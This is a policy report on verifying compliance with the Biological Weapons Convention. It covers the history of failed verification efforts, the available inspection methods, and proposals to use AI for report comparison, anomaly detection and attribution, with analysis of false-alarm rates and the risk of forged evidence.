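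Russia saw no need for the paragraph, arguing that nomination by a state party was guarantee enough and that opponents could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. India thought experience under the CWC had raised concerns about politicisation and suggested encouraging declarations without requiring them. Poland, citing its experience of the OPCW's board, said it had never seen a state abuse the rule there. Panama said the remedy under that board's rules is to ask the member to stay out of the affected work.

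False accusations are a risk, but Russia's alternative would not solve the main problem, because a government cannot credibly vouch for an expert's independence from itself. It might also know little about the expert's shares or consultancy work. This matters especially for AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them. Excluding all of them would leave the committee poorly informed, so members need to know what interests each expert has.

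Niger wanted the text to promise a membership "reflecting equitable geographical representation". Niger said the existing words, "with due reflection", promised only an effort. Most speakers supported Niger, and many also wanted a reference to gender balance. The United States wanted neither phrase and was the only delegation not to join a consensus that day. Pakistan offered new wording on the last afternoon, but Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo thought it weakened language that UN members had accepted long ago. With 25 experts to be chosen from 189 countries, a formula can only make it harder for the same few countries to fill most of the seats.

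Delegates agreed on two more paragraphs on 21 August by postponing a decision on the words "by consensus", according to the United Nations transcript. The agreed text may still change. Meyer told delegates on 20 August that he had "no doubt" they would reopen green (agreed) text in December, according to the United Nations.

### Can yearly advice keep up with AI?

If members asked about an AI model in December 2028 and received an answer in December 2029, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Temporary working groups would add expertise but would not necessarily produce answers faster. The OPCW's group on AI took almost 15 months, even though governments did not have to approve it unanimously.

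A committee could usefully spend a year on questions whose answers change more slowly than the models, such as how hard it is to turn a digital design into a living virus, which suppliers an attacker would need, or what training is missing in laboratories. Statements that AI cannot yet do something go out of date quickly, as the Trieste report shows. The committee could reduce this problem by naming, beside each such statement, the result that would overturn it. Members could then tell, without waiting for a new study, when part of the advice had expired. The warning signs in the National Academies' 2025 review work in much the same way.

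Forman and colleagues call for flexible tasking, so that governments can raise an urgent question outside the usual schedule, and want experts to be able to propose subjects themselves. They also recommend horizon scanning that uses members' professional networks, new publications, patents and industrial trends. The Reporting Committee could discuss its findings at the informal online meetings that delegates accepted in August, then issue a two-page update instead of waiting for the annual report.

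The draft may make such an update difficult. In the text that Meyer read out on 18 August, the experts would report on new developments "through the Review Group, upon their request", where "their" apparently refers to the states parties. On a strict reading, the experts could not issue a warning that nobody had asked for. Members could get around this with a standing request for prompt notice of important developments. They would also need to let the committee or its chair send a short, provisional note without every Review Group expert's agreement. The ISU could distribute the note to national contact points. However, a government that wants consensus for the annual report is unlikely to let an urgent note go out without it.

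## Why is the biological weapons ban so hard to verify?

A scientific committee could tell BWC members what a new technology makes possible, but not whether a particular government is using it to make weapons. That requires verification, which members have never agreed how to define. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, suggests a working definition: a process of collecting and analysing data that all states parties accept, tied to specific treaty obligations. He adds that the evidence will often fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt, so governments will have to make a political judgement. Littlewood (2024) and three other specialists, from India, Russia and the United States, disagreed even about the purpose of verification.

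### Almost nothing to count

Missiles are large, take years to build and have no civilian use, so a treaty can set a limit and inspectors can check it. Declared chemical weapons were handled similarly. States reported how many tonnes they had, and OPCW inspectors watched until all of it was destroyed. Cropper, Rath and Teo (2022), in *Creating a Verification Protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that this kind of accounting is not feasible in biology. One reason is that microbes reproduce, so inspectors who measure a laboratory's stock learn little about how much it could have a month later. Even a small stock can be dangerous.

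The equipment at a site doesn't prove what the site is for either. A vaccine factory grows microbes in the same kinds of vessels as a weapons plant would, employs people with the same training, and may hold dangerous organisms for good reasons. As Revill recounts, the Netherlands remarked in 1992 that nobody should expect to find a building with a sign announcing biological weapons work. The difference is the owner's intent, which may not be written down anywhere. Defence laboratories are the most awkward case, since some study weapons agents in order to protect against them. *Advancing transparency and building trust in biodefense* (2022) describes a King's College London project, led by Filippa Lentzos, on building trust where intent is unclear.

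Inspectors would also have many places to look. Revill cites a 2023 count of 51 working laboratories at the highest level of biological containment, about half of them smaller than a tennis court, and at least 57 more one level below. An inspectorate could probably keep up with these, but a weapons programme need not use any of them. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, warn that weapons could come from the far more numerous laboratories with lower containment, or from a network of small ones.

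### What the Soviet Union and Iraq hid

In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that when researchers later mapped the victims' movements, the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. At the time of the outbreak, the Soviet Union was one of the three governments formally responsible for looking after the BWC. Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's tectonic shifts and novel risks* lists the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes among those that Western intelligence agencies failed to identify.

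Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 and agreed with Britain and the United States to visit one another's sites. The visits ended within a few years in a dispute over access, and Russia's main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

Iraq had signed the BWC but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The UN Security Council then sent inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere in the country, but Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had compared Iraq's imports of nutrients for growing microbes with what its hospitals could plausibly use, and far too much was unaccounted for. Iraq had passed off its main production plant as an animal feed factory.

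Iraq's case is evidence for both sides of the argument about verification. Inspectors uncovered a hidden programme there, largely by comparing trade records with Iraq's cover story. But they needed four years, and they had powers that no government would accept unless it had just lost a war. Showing that the programme had ended was even harder, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it did not believe the programme had ended.

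### Twenty-one measures and a failed protocol

In 1991, the Gulf War made Iraq's suspected biological weapons an international concern and talks on the CWC were speeding up, so some governments saw an opportunity to strengthen the BWC too. Later that year, BWC members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group had no mandate to decide which measures governments would accept. It studied 21 measures, ranging from monitoring scientific publications to interviewing staff on site. In September 1993, it reported that some would strengthen the treaty if states used them in combination, although the technology for several was not yet good enough.

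The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 to negotiate a "verification protocol". Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, point out that the protocol also covered definitions, better confidence-building measures and the peaceful cooperation promised in Article X. By 2001 the draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. The organisation under discussion would have employed about 250 people and carried out about 100 visits and inspections a year, at an annual cost of $30 million, or about $53 million in 2023 money.

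In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to rescue the talks with his own compromise text. China, Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and three other states responded in May that the group should return to negotiating from the bracketed draft. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government rejected the compromise. Its stated reason was that the arrangement would be ineffective. Revill and colleagues add that the government wanted to protect its biodefence secrets, and that the American drug and biotechnology industries feared the theft of commercial information.

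The talks collapsed soon afterwards, and many governments blamed the United States. Western governments expressed disappointment, while some members of the Non-Aligned Movement were much harsher. The American rejection was the immediate cause, but it isn't clear that the protocol would have passed without it. Several other major powers shared some of the American concerns, and most Western governments had already replaced the word "verification" with phrases such as "enhancing confidence". Tóth also had yet to win over the seven states that objected to his method.

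This history helps explain why China, Russia and the Non-Aligned Movement keep asking for a binding protocol, and why the United States is wary of one. Negotiators may not be able to reuse either text from 2001, however. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Richard Guthrie writes that some of the compromises in them would make no sense today. He thinks the working papers have aged better, especially South Africa's on how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

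### Replies to the American objections

The Americans had a point about effectiveness. The planned inspectorate would have made 100 visits a year, too few to cover each of the 108 laboratories with the strictest containment once, let alone vaccine plants or universities. Supporters reply that a visit can be useful even if it finds no weapon, because it obliges a government to prepare a cover story that fits the building, staff, purchases and published research, and to keep it consistent for years. This is essentially the VEREX argument about combining measures. A decade after the rejection, VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, was still calling verification a "missing component" of the ban, in a debate collected in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011).

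The usual reply to concerns about **commercial secrets** is that companies already accept inspections under the CWC. Revill notes that the OPCW's 2023 budget paid for 162 inspections of chemical facilities. The CWC also lets an inspected site cover equipment and remove papers unrelated to the treaty. But in a biotechnology company the microbe may itself be the trade secret, and an inspector could carry it out on a swab. Nikita Smidovich, who worked on the UN inspections in Iraq, also thought the chemical industry had accepted the CWC partly out of "historical guilt" about its role in chemical weapons, which the biotechnology industry did not feel.

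The objection about biodefence is the hardest to answer. A military laboratory may know which diseases its country's vaccines would not stop, and no inspection rule makes it safe to show that to a rival. Negotiators could limit what inspectors see, but the inspectors would then learn less about whether the country is complying. Others shared American officials' concern, and any country with a serious biodefence programme has the same reason to hesitate.

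### What each method could find

Since 1993 the available tools have improved. Commercial satellites, for instance, can now pick out details about 30 centimetres across. Paxton and Yassif (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, compiled a long list of options for collecting data, the procedures to go with them and the institutions that might run them. They want members to hold a "VEREX 2.0", as Revill, Borrie and Lennane had suggested in 2022, and the open-ended group on verification in the current Geneva draft could do much of that work. The main methods have different blind spots:

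| Method | What it could detect | Cost in secrecy | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions between a state's reports and other records | Low, since the state chooses what to write | Anything the state leaves out |
| Routine visits | A declared site that does not fit its stated purpose | Moderate, since visitors see layouts and processes | Undeclared sites |
| Challenge inspections | Suspicious work at a site that another state has named | High, since they may reach military laboratories | Sites that nobody suspects |
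| Sampling | Organisms that do not belong to the declared work | High, since a sample may contain a company's own strain | The reason an organism is there |
| Investigating alleged use | Whether an outbreak was deliberate, and perhaps its source | Low, except for the accused state | Programmes that have not yet harmed anyone |
| Open-source monitoring | New buildings, odd purchases, scientists who stop publishing | Low, since the information is already public | Unpublished work in ordinary buildings |
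| Peer review | Poor safety rules and errors in a state's own reports | Low, since the host decides what to show | Anything the host does not show |

Sampling comes closest to physical proof, but the results are hard to interpret without a declaration of what the site does. Inspectors would expect to find a dangerous bacterium in a plant that makes a vaccine against it, but not in one that claims to make yogurt cultures. Portable DNA sequencers, which Zakaria and Naik include among the newer tools, might let inspectors analyse a sample on site and take away only the result. That would protect the company's strain, but no second laboratory could then check the finding.

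**Open-source monitoring** is the method governments can use without anyone's permission, and many surely do, but its official use is contested. In August 2025, when delegates discussed having the ISU compile factual information from the yearly reports, Iran insisted that the unit should not draw on open sources, according to the machine transcript published by the United Nations (2025). At the same meeting, Switzerland asked for the text to mention voluntary transparency exercises, which include **peer review**. States find these exercises easy to accept, largely because the host stays in control.

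Combining methods helps because an innocent explanation for one oddity may not explain another. A new building behind a military fence is common, but other states have good reason to worry if its staff have also stopped publishing, its purchases go through a front company and the government won't answer questions about it under Article V. Revill lists signs of this kind, which he adapted from a 2013 British paper, and warns that hardly any of them means much alone.

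Several of the signs on the British list measure openness instead of compliance. A state that never sends its yearly report and has no law against biological weapons scores badly, but its health ministry may just be short of staff. A rich state with a secret weapons programme could score well by reporting on time and passing strong laws.

### How little the yearly reports can prove

The confidence-building reports are the only information that members regularly exchange, so they show what outsiders can check today. Participation has been rising, but Daniel Feakes told delegates in August 2025 that only 63 states had reported in each of the previous six years. The simplest way to notice that a programme has changed is to follow a laboratory through an unbroken run of recent reports, and nobody can do that for the other two-thirds of members.

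Feakes also described his office's poll of the national officials who write the reports. Of those polled, 42% had done the job for only a year or two, and nearly half said they needed guidance or substantial help. Some officials lack the legal authority to demand information from other ministries or laboratories in their own country. A report may therefore omit a facility because the government hid it, an official made a mistake, or a university didn't answer an e-mail, and readers can't tell which from the reports alone.

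The forms have barely changed since 1991, when scientists had not yet sequenced any bacterium's genome. Form G covers facilities that make human vaccines, and Russia wants it to cover animal vaccines too. States also interpret some questions differently, so comparisons between countries are unreliable. The ISU counts the reports but does not analyse their content, though Switzerland wants it to. In the poll, 77% of the officials saw value in discussing the reports collectively.

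No one at the August meeting claimed that the reports amount to verification. Russia and Iran said explicitly that they do not, in support of their demand for a binding system. Switzerland and Panama think the reports could help build one. Some of the forms could become compulsory declarations, and Panama suggested that they might also help inspectors choose sites to visit. This seems the most promising use for them, but it could lead governments to disclose less now if they expect their voluntary reports to guide inspectors later.

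### A method from nuclear safeguards

Researchers at VERTIC and King's College London have tried to find out more systematically what the reports miss. They borrowed acquisition path analysis from the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. For each country, the IAEA works out the plausible routes to material for a bomb and the steps along each route, then directs its inspectors to where they would have the best chance of detecting one of those steps.

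The researchers applied the same logic to invented biological weapons programmes, UNIDIR reported in September 2026. They followed each scenario from obtaining an agent to having a weapon and listed the "observables", or signs that somebody outside the programme might notice. They then asked which monitoring and verification measures would detect each sign. They found important gaps when they tested the existing confidence-building reports this way.

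The gaps in the reports are already known, but the method is useful because it replaces a general argument about whether verification "works" with smaller questions. If a proposed visit would reveal a trace that no declaration can, negotiators can ask whether finding it is worth the intrusion and the money. If two measures would reveal the same trace, negotiators can keep the cheaper one, or keep both so that a cheat has to evade two checks.

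The analogy with nuclear weapons is loose, however. Every route to a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and the IAEA can keep accounts of them. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck and many more possible routes, and the results leave out any route the analysts did not imagine. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so the study shows which traces a measure could capture but not how often real inspectors would notice them. Researchers who continue this work will have to decide how much to publish, because a complete table of what each measure misses would help a government planning to cheat.

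### An alarm for industrial fermenters

VERIBIO, a project of the University of Hamburg and the Hamburg University of Technology, deals with ordinary biotechnology factories, which are among the hardest settings for inspectors. Its researchers want to recognise weapons-related activity during development or production, before anyone uses a weapon. They are working on an early-warning system for industrial processes that would not expose company secrets, according to the University of Hamburg's *VERIBIO*.

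The idea relies on each strain of bacteria growing in a characteristic way. UNIDIR reports that the researchers are using an anomaly-detection model, which is AI that learns what normal looks like and flags departures from it. If a company declared that a vessel contained a strain that makes an industrial enzyme, the model would compare the "fingerprint" of the running process with the one expected for that strain. The pattern should be different if somebody had replaced the strain with one that makes something harmful. In principle, an inspector could check that the process matches the declaration without seeing the recipe.

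The work is at an early stage, and the hard part will be avoiding false alarms. Real factories change suppliers, suffer contamination and have sensors that drift, any of which could alter the pattern. A company that had to explain every false alarm to foreign inspectors would soon stop cooperating. The system would also miss any undeclared plant. It would suit a regime in which states already report their factories and accept some monitoring, and the BWC is far from being such a regime.

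VERIBIO's researchers are consulting industry from the start because companies have opposed inspections in the past. Their partners include the German biotechnology association, the armed forces' microbiology institute, the foreign ministry and UNIDIR. Working with these groups should make the design more practical, but UNIDIR's favourable account of the project comes from one of its partners.

### How good would verification have to be?

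Late in the Cold War, American officials called a treaty effectively verifiable if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. People who call the biological weapons ban unverifiable usually have something like this standard in mind. The BWC probably fails it and may always fail it, because a significant violation can be small and quick, and can take place indoors. Zakaria and Naik, who favour verification, accept that nobody can verify all biological research.

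Revill instead judges a regime by whether it is inexpensive to run and whether the risk of detection discourages cheating. Paxton and Yassif, in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, likewise start from the difficulty of knowing what happens inside countries and look for ways to make the weapons less attractive. On this view, even a modest chance of detection can help. If inspectors had a 10% chance of exposing a programme each year, independent of other years, they would have a 65% chance of exposing it within ten years, and the Soviet programme lasted much longer than that.

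But 10% is an assumption, and nobody has good evidence for the true figure. An inspection that finds nothing can also do harm if it makes a cheating state look compliant. Verification could also flag innocent states. The Combating Terrorism Center cites a finding by the biological weapons expert Seth Carus that at most eight states had programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015. Suppose eight of today's 189 members were cheating, and a verification system caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. It would flag about seven guilty states and 18 innocent ones. An accusation based on that result alone would be wrong more than 70% of the time.

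Some researchers therefore want to grade states on a scale instead of judging them simply compliant or non-compliant. Zakaria and Naik propose grades that range from full compliance to deliberate violation, with states that are still building up their controls in between. Weak states would get help, and any state could appeal. Zakaria and Naik would also combine the confidence-building reports with what governments already tell the World Health Organization and the UN about disease and weapons controls, and rank further measures by how much they deter relative to their cost.

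Bijl and colleagues propose scoring individual facilities from 1 to 4 on each of technical risk, management, negligence and transparency, and using the average to determine how worried others should be. They want to avoid having to prove intent, which they consider practically impossible, and to be able to investigate dangerous carelessness as well.

Governments can accept a scale more easily than an accusation, but averaging the scores can hide a serious warning sign. A laboratory that scored 4 for refusing all outside scrutiny and 1 on everything else would average 1.75, close to the grade for peaceful but slightly sloppy work. The scheme also infers bad intent from missing safeguards, but a well-funded weapons programme might have excellent safeguards to protect its own staff from infection. Both proposals look better suited to raising laboratory standards and deciding where to ask questions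 than to catching a state determined to hide a weapons programme.

*How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) describes the problem as a gap between what is technically possible and what members consider politically feasible and affordable. Cost is part of that problem but not the main obstacle. The inspectorate planned in the 1990s would cost roughly 25 times as much as the BWC's meetings and support unit, which cost about $2.1 million in 2023, but the IAEA budgeted $164 million for nuclear verification in 2022 alone.

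Deterrence also depends on what happens to a state that gets caught. A government that can count on a veto in the Security Council has less to fear from a 65% chance of exposure than one that can't. Better sensors won't change this, which is partly why Revill, Borrie and Lennane want members to agree on how to raise, answer and refer an accusation, as well as how to gather the evidence.

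## Could AI check compliance with the biological weapons ban?

On 23 September 2025, President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention, and said the United States would lead the work. The announcement surprised people who follow the treaty, because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 and had been wary of verification ever since. Trump did not explain what the system would do. Researchers have since identified some tasks AI could take on. Most would help officials decide where to look but would not establish that a government has broken the treaty.

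### Two minutes in New York and a lunchtime in Geneva

Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on biological weapons. He blamed the coronavirus pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", said many countries were continuing dangerous research, and hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders compared the scripted and improvised passages in a blog post, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026). He concluded that the verification proposal was in the prepared text and therefore probably had the whole administration's approval. But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. According to a rumour in Geneva, which Zanders could not confirm, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. That would explain why there was no background paper.

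American diplomats repeated the offer in the General Assembly's First Committee in October. In the general debate, the United States (2025) said Trump had encouraged countries to join "a U.S.-led AI verification initiative". It also said it would introduce no resolutions of its own that year, so other governments had no US text to support. By 22 October, in a statement on chemical and biological weapons, the United States (2025) was describing "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation instead of a single system. The broader wording made the offer easier to fulfil, since almost any useful software would count.

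The BWC Working Group's December session was the obvious place to give details of the initiative, but the United States submitted no working paper there. Its mission in Geneva did brief several delegations a few days beforehand. One person who attended told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but lacked a concrete vision.

On 15 December the United States held a side event during the one-day Meeting of States Parties. The flyer, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions for discussion, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. Officials from the Departments of Health, Energy and War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) followed him. According to Zanders, DiNanno said AI could help with:

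- improving the yearly confidence-building reports
- collecting the information for those reports and filling in the forms
- flagging research that might be a problem
- national work such as monitoring supply chains, detecting an attack early and investigating who was responsible
- screening orders for custom DNA

Of these, flagging research comes closest to checking whether another state is complying. Supply-chain data and investigations could also contribute, but DiNanno presented them as steps a government would take at home. He said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification in his last paragraph, calling for new thinking but not mentioning AI. The other officials talked mainly about drugs, vaccines, disease monitoring and technical standards. A representative of a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone would show that AI-assisted verification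 worked and keep people's confidence in it, but the speakers avoided the question.

### Russia's welcome and the argument over what to do with the offer

Dmitry Peskov, President Putin's spokesman, quickly called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested that states negotiate it and write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* Russia's tone had changed after years of accusing the United States of weapons work in Ukraine. But the praise committed Russia to little, because there was no proposal to accept. Russia has also long wanted verification written into an agreement, and the United States has been more reluctant.

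Most other governments said nothing in public, and Zanders thinks this silence probably prompted the side event. Two months after the speech, China restated its demand for a binding protocol.

Zanders expected a serious proposal to come with a concept note, or at least an official who could explain it, but he heard an introductory talk on AI. He also asked why such a senior official spoke at a side event. In 29 years of BWC meetings, he could recall only three earlier visits at that level, by John Bolton, Ellen Tauscher and Hillary Clinton, and all three had addressed the delegates in the meeting itself.

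Fluegel (2025), a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that AI will not solve verification. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, written shortly before the December meetings, he advises treating the speech as a political signal. Trump dislikes multilateral bodies but had promised to strengthen one, and diplomats could use his words to get American support for things they already wanted. For example, the United States could supply poorer members with AI tools for medical research and writing their yearly reports. The United States would gain a market for its technology, and the recipients would get some of the cooperation promised in Article X. Fluegel warns that the administration might drop the idea or take it to another forum if nobody responds.

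So far Zanders has been right about the substance. It isn't clear that the United States has produced a design since December 2025, although it organised another side event with Germany in August 2026 on using AI to carry out the treaty. Staffing may be part of the reason. Biden's White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of his term. By August 2026 a handful of people covered the subject, including a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time employee of RAND, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

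Some evidence also supports Fluegel's view. In 2026 American delegates argued over which articles a new verification group should cover, more engagement than the United States had offered for most of the previous 25 years. But nobody can tell whether the speech caused this, and the delegates also questioned the phrase about legally binding measures.

### Five tasks and the data they need

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, by Smith, Brockmann and Bromley of SIPRI (2026), concentrates on routine work such as record-keeping and export licensing, where companies and governments already use AI. It describes the use of AI to verify the BWC as "largely conceptual". *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an article in the student-run Georgetown Security Studies Review, is more hopeful, but its author also wants AI to assist people, not rule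 on compliance.

**Comparing the yearly reports** is the easiest task to start with. The reports arrive in several languages, as scanned pages, electronic forms and free text. A language model could translate them and put the facilities, activities and laws they mention into one table. If a country listed four high-containment laboratories last year and three this year, the software would flag the change, and an official could ask whether a laboratory had closed or somebody had forgotten to list it. The OPCW's experts want much the same for chemical declarations, though those are compulsory and inspectors can follow them up.

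Smith and colleagues report that nobody had used AI for the BWC reports as of March 2026. They suggest that governments run the checks on their own drafts before sending them, perhaps with a secure model connected to the ministry's files. This might also lead to more reports. Fifty-three of the 189 members had sent none since 2020, and Smith and colleagues attribute such gaps more to a lack of staff than to political resistance. But an overworked official might sign whatever the software drafts without knowing where the information came from.

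**Scanning publications and trade data** would cover what states leave out. Software could search papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices for, say, an active laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing or sharply changed what it bought. UN inspectors in Iraq did something similar by hand with import records. Publishers, patent offices, customs authorities and companies hold the data, and some of it is expensive or secret. The data are also easy to misread. A laboratory may publish less because it lost a grant or because a company now pays for the work.

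Another problem with trade data is recognising the items that matter. Smith and colleagues report that general-purpose chatbots frequently misclassify products when given the export control lists and a technical description. The lists contain layers of conditions and exceptions, and the chatbots both treat harmless goods as controlled and miss controlled ones. Some companies now use software in which the exporter answers a series of questions and hard cases go to a specialist. South Korea's nuclear control institute has a system that does the initial sorting of nuclear items, but officials make the decision.

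**Using AI to read satellite images** would help most with sites already under suspicion. Commercial operators sell the images, and software can compare hundreds of them to find a new fence, building or road, which could help inspectors plan a visit. Nuclear researchers have also tested machine learning on surveillance video from inspected plants, where the cameras record known objects in known places. A biological weapons programme could fit inside an ordinary building, so there might be nothing distinctive to film.

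**Reviewing laboratory records** would bring AI closest to the laboratory's actual work. Many laboratories use software that keeps time-stamped records of samples, supplies, equipment and the people who enter a room. A model can learn the normal pattern and flag departures from it, such as supplies that don't match the approved project. Drug manufacturers already use AI to spot irregularities in production. AI could also help national regulators, whose inspectors visit only occasionally and spend much of their time reconciling records kept in different formats.

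But the laboratory owns the records. Checking them might catch an employee who steals a sample, but a state that runs a secret programme controls the laboratory, the logs and the regulator, and can keep a false set of records alongside the real one. VERIBIO's planned alarm for fermenters would avoid part of this problem by using measurements from the fermentation process.

**Attributing an outbreak** means working out whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who was responsible. Investigators would need genetic sequences from patients, samples, and records of where and when people fell ill. AI could compare the sequences with known strains, look for signs of engineering and model how the disease spread. Hospitals, health ministries and laboratories hold most of this evidence, and some of them may answer to the government under suspicion. In June 2026 the Bipartisan Commission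 on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, made AI one of its technology priorities. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) lists forensics and attribution among the areas where the commission wants the United States to invest, which suggests that these uses still need a good deal of development.

| Task | Who holds the data | Nearest existing use |
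|---|---|---|
| Comparing yearly reports | The ISU and the states parties | Document checks by customs and financial regulators |
| Scanning publications and trade | Publishers, companies, customs authorities | Sorting of goods for export licences |
| Reading satellite images | Commercial operators, intelligence agencies | Research on video from nuclear sites |
| Reviewing laboratory records | The laboratories | Monitoring in drug factories |
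| Attributing an outbreak | Hospitals, health ministries, laboratories | Research on predicting what a DNA sequence does |

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for any of these tasks in monitoring the BWC, and the existing uses don't provide one either. A drug factory has thousands of ordinary production runs and some known failures to learn from. A false alarm there takes up an hour of an engineer's time, while a false alarm about biological weapons could start a diplomatic crisis.

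### Five illicit sites among 50,000

A hypothetical example shows how accurate the software would have to be. In it, five of the world's 50,000 biological facilities are secretly working on weapons, and a monitoring system detects 95% of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That accuracy would be impressive for such a difficult task.

On average, the system would flag 4.75 of the five illicit sites and 1% of the 49,995 innocent ones, or about 500. Fewer than five of the roughly 505 alarms would be real, so anyone who treated an alarm as proof of guilt would be wrong about 99% of the time.

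Catching more of the illicit sites barely helps. If the system found all five, the real share of the alarms would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| Innocent sites wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms (average) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 4.75 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 4.75 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 4.75 | 49% |

If a system catches nearly all illicit sites, about half its alarms will be real when its false-alarm rate equals the share of sites that are illicit. Here that share is five in 50,000, or 0.01%. If only one facility in the world were illicit, the false-alarm rate would have to be five times lower for about half the alarms to be real.

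Even the worst version in the table has some use. A site chosen at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being illicit, while a flagged site has a chance of about one in 106. An agency with too few analysts would much rather start with 505 sites than 50,000. But at two working days per alarm, checking the 505 sites would take about 1,010 days, or a year's work for between four and five people. The ISU has about that many officers in total, and they already have full-time work. Desk research might also fail to clear a site, because the analyst would see the same public information that set off the alarm.

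### Why nobody can measure the error rates yet

Both rates in the example are guesses, and testing them would be hard. To measure how many illicit sites a system catches, researchers need sites known to have been illicit. Few programmes have been confirmed, and the best documented, in the Soviet Union and Iraq, date from before most laboratories kept digital records. Software trained on those cases might miss a modern weapons programme.

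Testing on a handful of cases also provides little statistical evidence that a system works well. Suppose researchers tested the system on five known weapons sites and it detected all of them. A system that detects only 55% of such sites would still have a 5% chance of doing that, so the result wouldn't rule out a mediocre detector.

To show with 95% confidence that a system wrongly flags no more than 0.01% of innocent sites, researchers would have to run it on about 30,000 of them without a single alarm. They would also have to know that all 30,000 were innocent. If the system flagged a hidden weapons site that they had assumed was innocent, they would count a correct alarm as an error and might then adjust the software to ignore it.

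Simulated programmes could fill part of the gap. The digital exercise Cassidy Nelson suggested, for example, could show whether AI finds planted clues in public data. It would measure performance only against deceptions the organisers had thought of, but it could still identify systems that miss the easy ones.

Governments could measure false alarms more directly by running the software on their own facilities. Suppose ten countries with nothing to hide submitted 3,000 facilities and the system flagged 30. Their officials could investigate each case with full access, publish the 1% rate and explain what had caused the errors. Other states would have to trust that the ten were telling the truth, but the figure would be much better than any available today.

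In its response to Trump's speech, the American non-profit NTI said its biology programme was pursuing "a pilot initiative to test methods" in this area, but gave no design, data or results. NTI had earlier used machine learning to look for signs of nuclear proliferation, and its report by Paxton and Yassif recommended using AI to find signals of high-risk biological work. NTI also said technology must be part of a wider strategy that includes better yearly reports, a stronger ISU and regular scientific reviews.

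The Georgetown Security Studies Review article proposes a voluntary one-year trial that uses only yearly reports and public information. States would add a few machine-readable fields to the forms, and the ISU would upgrade its website. The organisers would judge success by whether reports became more complete, how many states took part, how many questions states asked one another and resolved, and whether they found the process fair. These are sensible measures of whether diplomats like the system, but they would not show how often its alarms are right. A trial should therefore also count the alarms that turn out to have an innocent explanation.

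### Objections and possible safeguards

Many AI models produce results without a reliable explanation of how they reached them. Richard Guthrie raised this problem in CBW Events in December 2025, asking whether anyone would trust a global verification system whose outputs nobody could explain. The problem is smaller when people can check the result themselves. If software finds that two yearly reports disagree about the number of laboratories, any diplomat can compare them. But a government accused because software gave a laboratory a "risk score" of 87, based on thousands of faint patterns, has nothing specific to answer. Designers could limit the system to findings that a person can check against the original documents, but it would then miss some of the subtle patterns that people want AI to detect.

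Smith and colleagues want people to keep responsibility for every final judgement and to record how the software influenced it. This only works if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. But they have a reason to pass on too many alarms, because they will be blamed if they clear a site that turns out to be a weapons plant and probably won't be if they pass on a false alarm.

**False evidence** could let governments manipulate the system in a dispute. A government might publish forged purchase orders that make a rival's vaccine institute look suspicious, and the result would appear to be the software's own finding. The same government could hide its own work by putting large numbers of dull but false papers online. AI would make such forgeries cheaper to produce. The Trench, introducing a later post on "evidence poisoning", points out that accusations of chemical and biological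 weapons use already set off information wars in which each side calls the other's evidence fake.

Testers could attack the system regularly to find such weaknesses, and analysts could refuse to act on information from a single source. Smith and colleagues also discuss distributed ledgers, shared records in which each document gets a time stamp and a digital fingerprint. If somebody later altered an inventory, its fingerprint would no longer match. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the original document was accurate. Businesses have also found such systems hard to sustain, and IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed theirs after too few firms joined.

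**Unequal access to data** could make the system unfair to open countries. It would have much more information about a state that publishes its research, budgets and inspection results than about a secretive one. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 74 of the 113 states that sent yearly reports kept them restricted, so a system limited to public reports would have only 39. Governments would soon notice that publishing more led to more questions. A system run for the states parties could also use the restricted reports, but some governments might then stop sending them.

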